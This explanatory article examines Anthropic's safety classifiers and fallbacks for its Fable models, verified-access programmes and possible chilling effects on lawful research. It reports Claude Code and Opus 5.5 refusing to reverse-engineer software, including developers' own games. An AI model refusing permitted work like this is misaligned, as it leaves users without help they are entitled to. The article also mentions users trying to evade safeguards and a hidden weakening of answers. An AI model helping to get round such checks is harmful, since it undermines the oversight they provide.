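| Distillation | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Outright block on attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
| Frontier AI development | Hidden weakening of Fable's answers | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |

When a fallback happens, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they choose what to do. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again. That should help users who wondered whether rewording a blocked question would count as bypassing the safeguards, which the company's usage policy forbids.

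Some details could also make users more cautious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a block with words they never typed. Anthropic also charges for some requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development that it blocks before Fable has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes trial and error more expensive for people trying to evade the safeguards, but a student whose harmless question is blocked pays it too. Anthropic says these areas had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but the help page doesn't give the rates.

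Anthropic loosened its limits on cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The new model may look for vulnerabilities in software but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic had already let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities in July, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another. These measures differ because interventions also fall when a company permits something it used to forbid. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to such a change, so the classifier's accuracy may have improved by less than 60%.

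### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic runs verification programmes for people whose work falls under the restrictions. Its Cyber Verification Program first gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biologists. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, researchers and security teams could apply for access to the newest model through the two programmes, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

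Verification lets Anthropic keep a broad restriction for the public without shutting out every expert. Accepted researchers get safeguards designed for professional work and no longer have to guess whether each question will be allowed. But applicants must tell the company who they are and what they work on, which may put off people who dislike being watched.

The programmes also favour people who belong to institutions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate discount plan for principal investigators at universities and non-profit institutions, who can add members of their labs. A second-year student might get cheaper access to Claude that way, but the plan doesn't lift the limits on biology. Students working alone, independent researchers and novelists are left with Opus for toxicology.

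### Reports of new limits on reverse engineering

In October, users complained about a restriction they had to piece together themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, they reported that Claude Code and the model Opus 5.5 were refusing to reverse-engineer software, which means working out how a finished program operates. People do this to convert old games to new systems, for example. Some developers said Claude had refused to work on their own games.

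One user posted the supposed text of a new rule, under which the model should build original games but not recreate "a specific existing game". Tom's Hardware suggests that Anthropic wanted to limit a flood of cloned games. Scammers had threatened to copy some developers' demos and release full versions first. That would be a good reason for a rule, but the article relies on users' accounts and calls the rule alleged. The refusals may also have had more than one cause, since a ban on copying games wouldn't explain why Claude refused to work on a developer's own project.

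These limits apply to Opus 5.5, not Fable, but they are a useful comparison with the August revision. Biologists could read an official summary of what had changed, while game developers were comparing screenshots and quoting a rule whose wording they couldn't confirm. If the quoted rule is genuine, Anthropic could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing it, and cloners would have learned little beyond the fact that cloning is forbidden. If it isn't genuine, some developers may be avoiding work that Anthropic allows.

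### Complaints, departures and silence

Nobody appears to have measured whether these limits led researchers to avoid lawful subjects. The public evidence is mostly complaints, and people who complain about a blocked question have already asked it. There would be a chilling effect only if they, or someone who heard about the block, then stopped asking similar questions.

Some users may have left or thought about leaving. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one person's account, and his company benefits when customers use several models. Even if many users did leave, a biologist who takes a question to another chatbot is still pursuing it.

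Lambert's statement about being unable to trust Fable comes closer to self-censorship, since it covers a whole field of work. But Lambert feared bad answers, not a penalty or a reviewer. Mowshowitz's warning that "you can't have people nervous to talk to your model" is a reasonable prediction about other users, but Mowshowitz supports it with angry posts rather than a count of questions people decided not to ask.

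The hidden limit was also too short-lived for a good before-and-after study. Anthropic announced it on 9 June, reversed it within about two days and suspended the whole model on 12 June. Researchers could not separate any fall in questions about AI development after that from the effect of the suspension, and there was no earlier period when people used Fable without the limit.

The August revision offers a better test because Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform first, and the versions of Fable that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell were to follow. The company could check whether harmless biology questions increased sooner on the services that got the new classifier first. An earlier increase there would suggest that the old blocks had been putting people off. It wouldn't show that they had been afraid, because people also come back when a product starts giving better answers.

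Anthropic could study fear more directly by comparing users whose harmless questions scored just above the classifier's threshold with users whose questions scored just below it. The two groups would have asked very similar questions, but only the first would have seen a notice. If the first group then asked fewer lawful biology questions across Opus and Fable over the next month than the second, the fallback had discouraged them. Anthropic could also use a short survey to find out whether they had taken their questions elsewhere or worried about their accounts.

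A change in data storage might help isolate the effect of being watched. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable traffic to be kept for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and promised to log every time its staff looked at it. It is now introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review, though the classifiers still run. If employees asked more sensitive questions after their company switched, Anthropic's reviewers probably contributed to the earlier reluctance, whereas a drop in such questions may mean that employees are more afraid of their employer.
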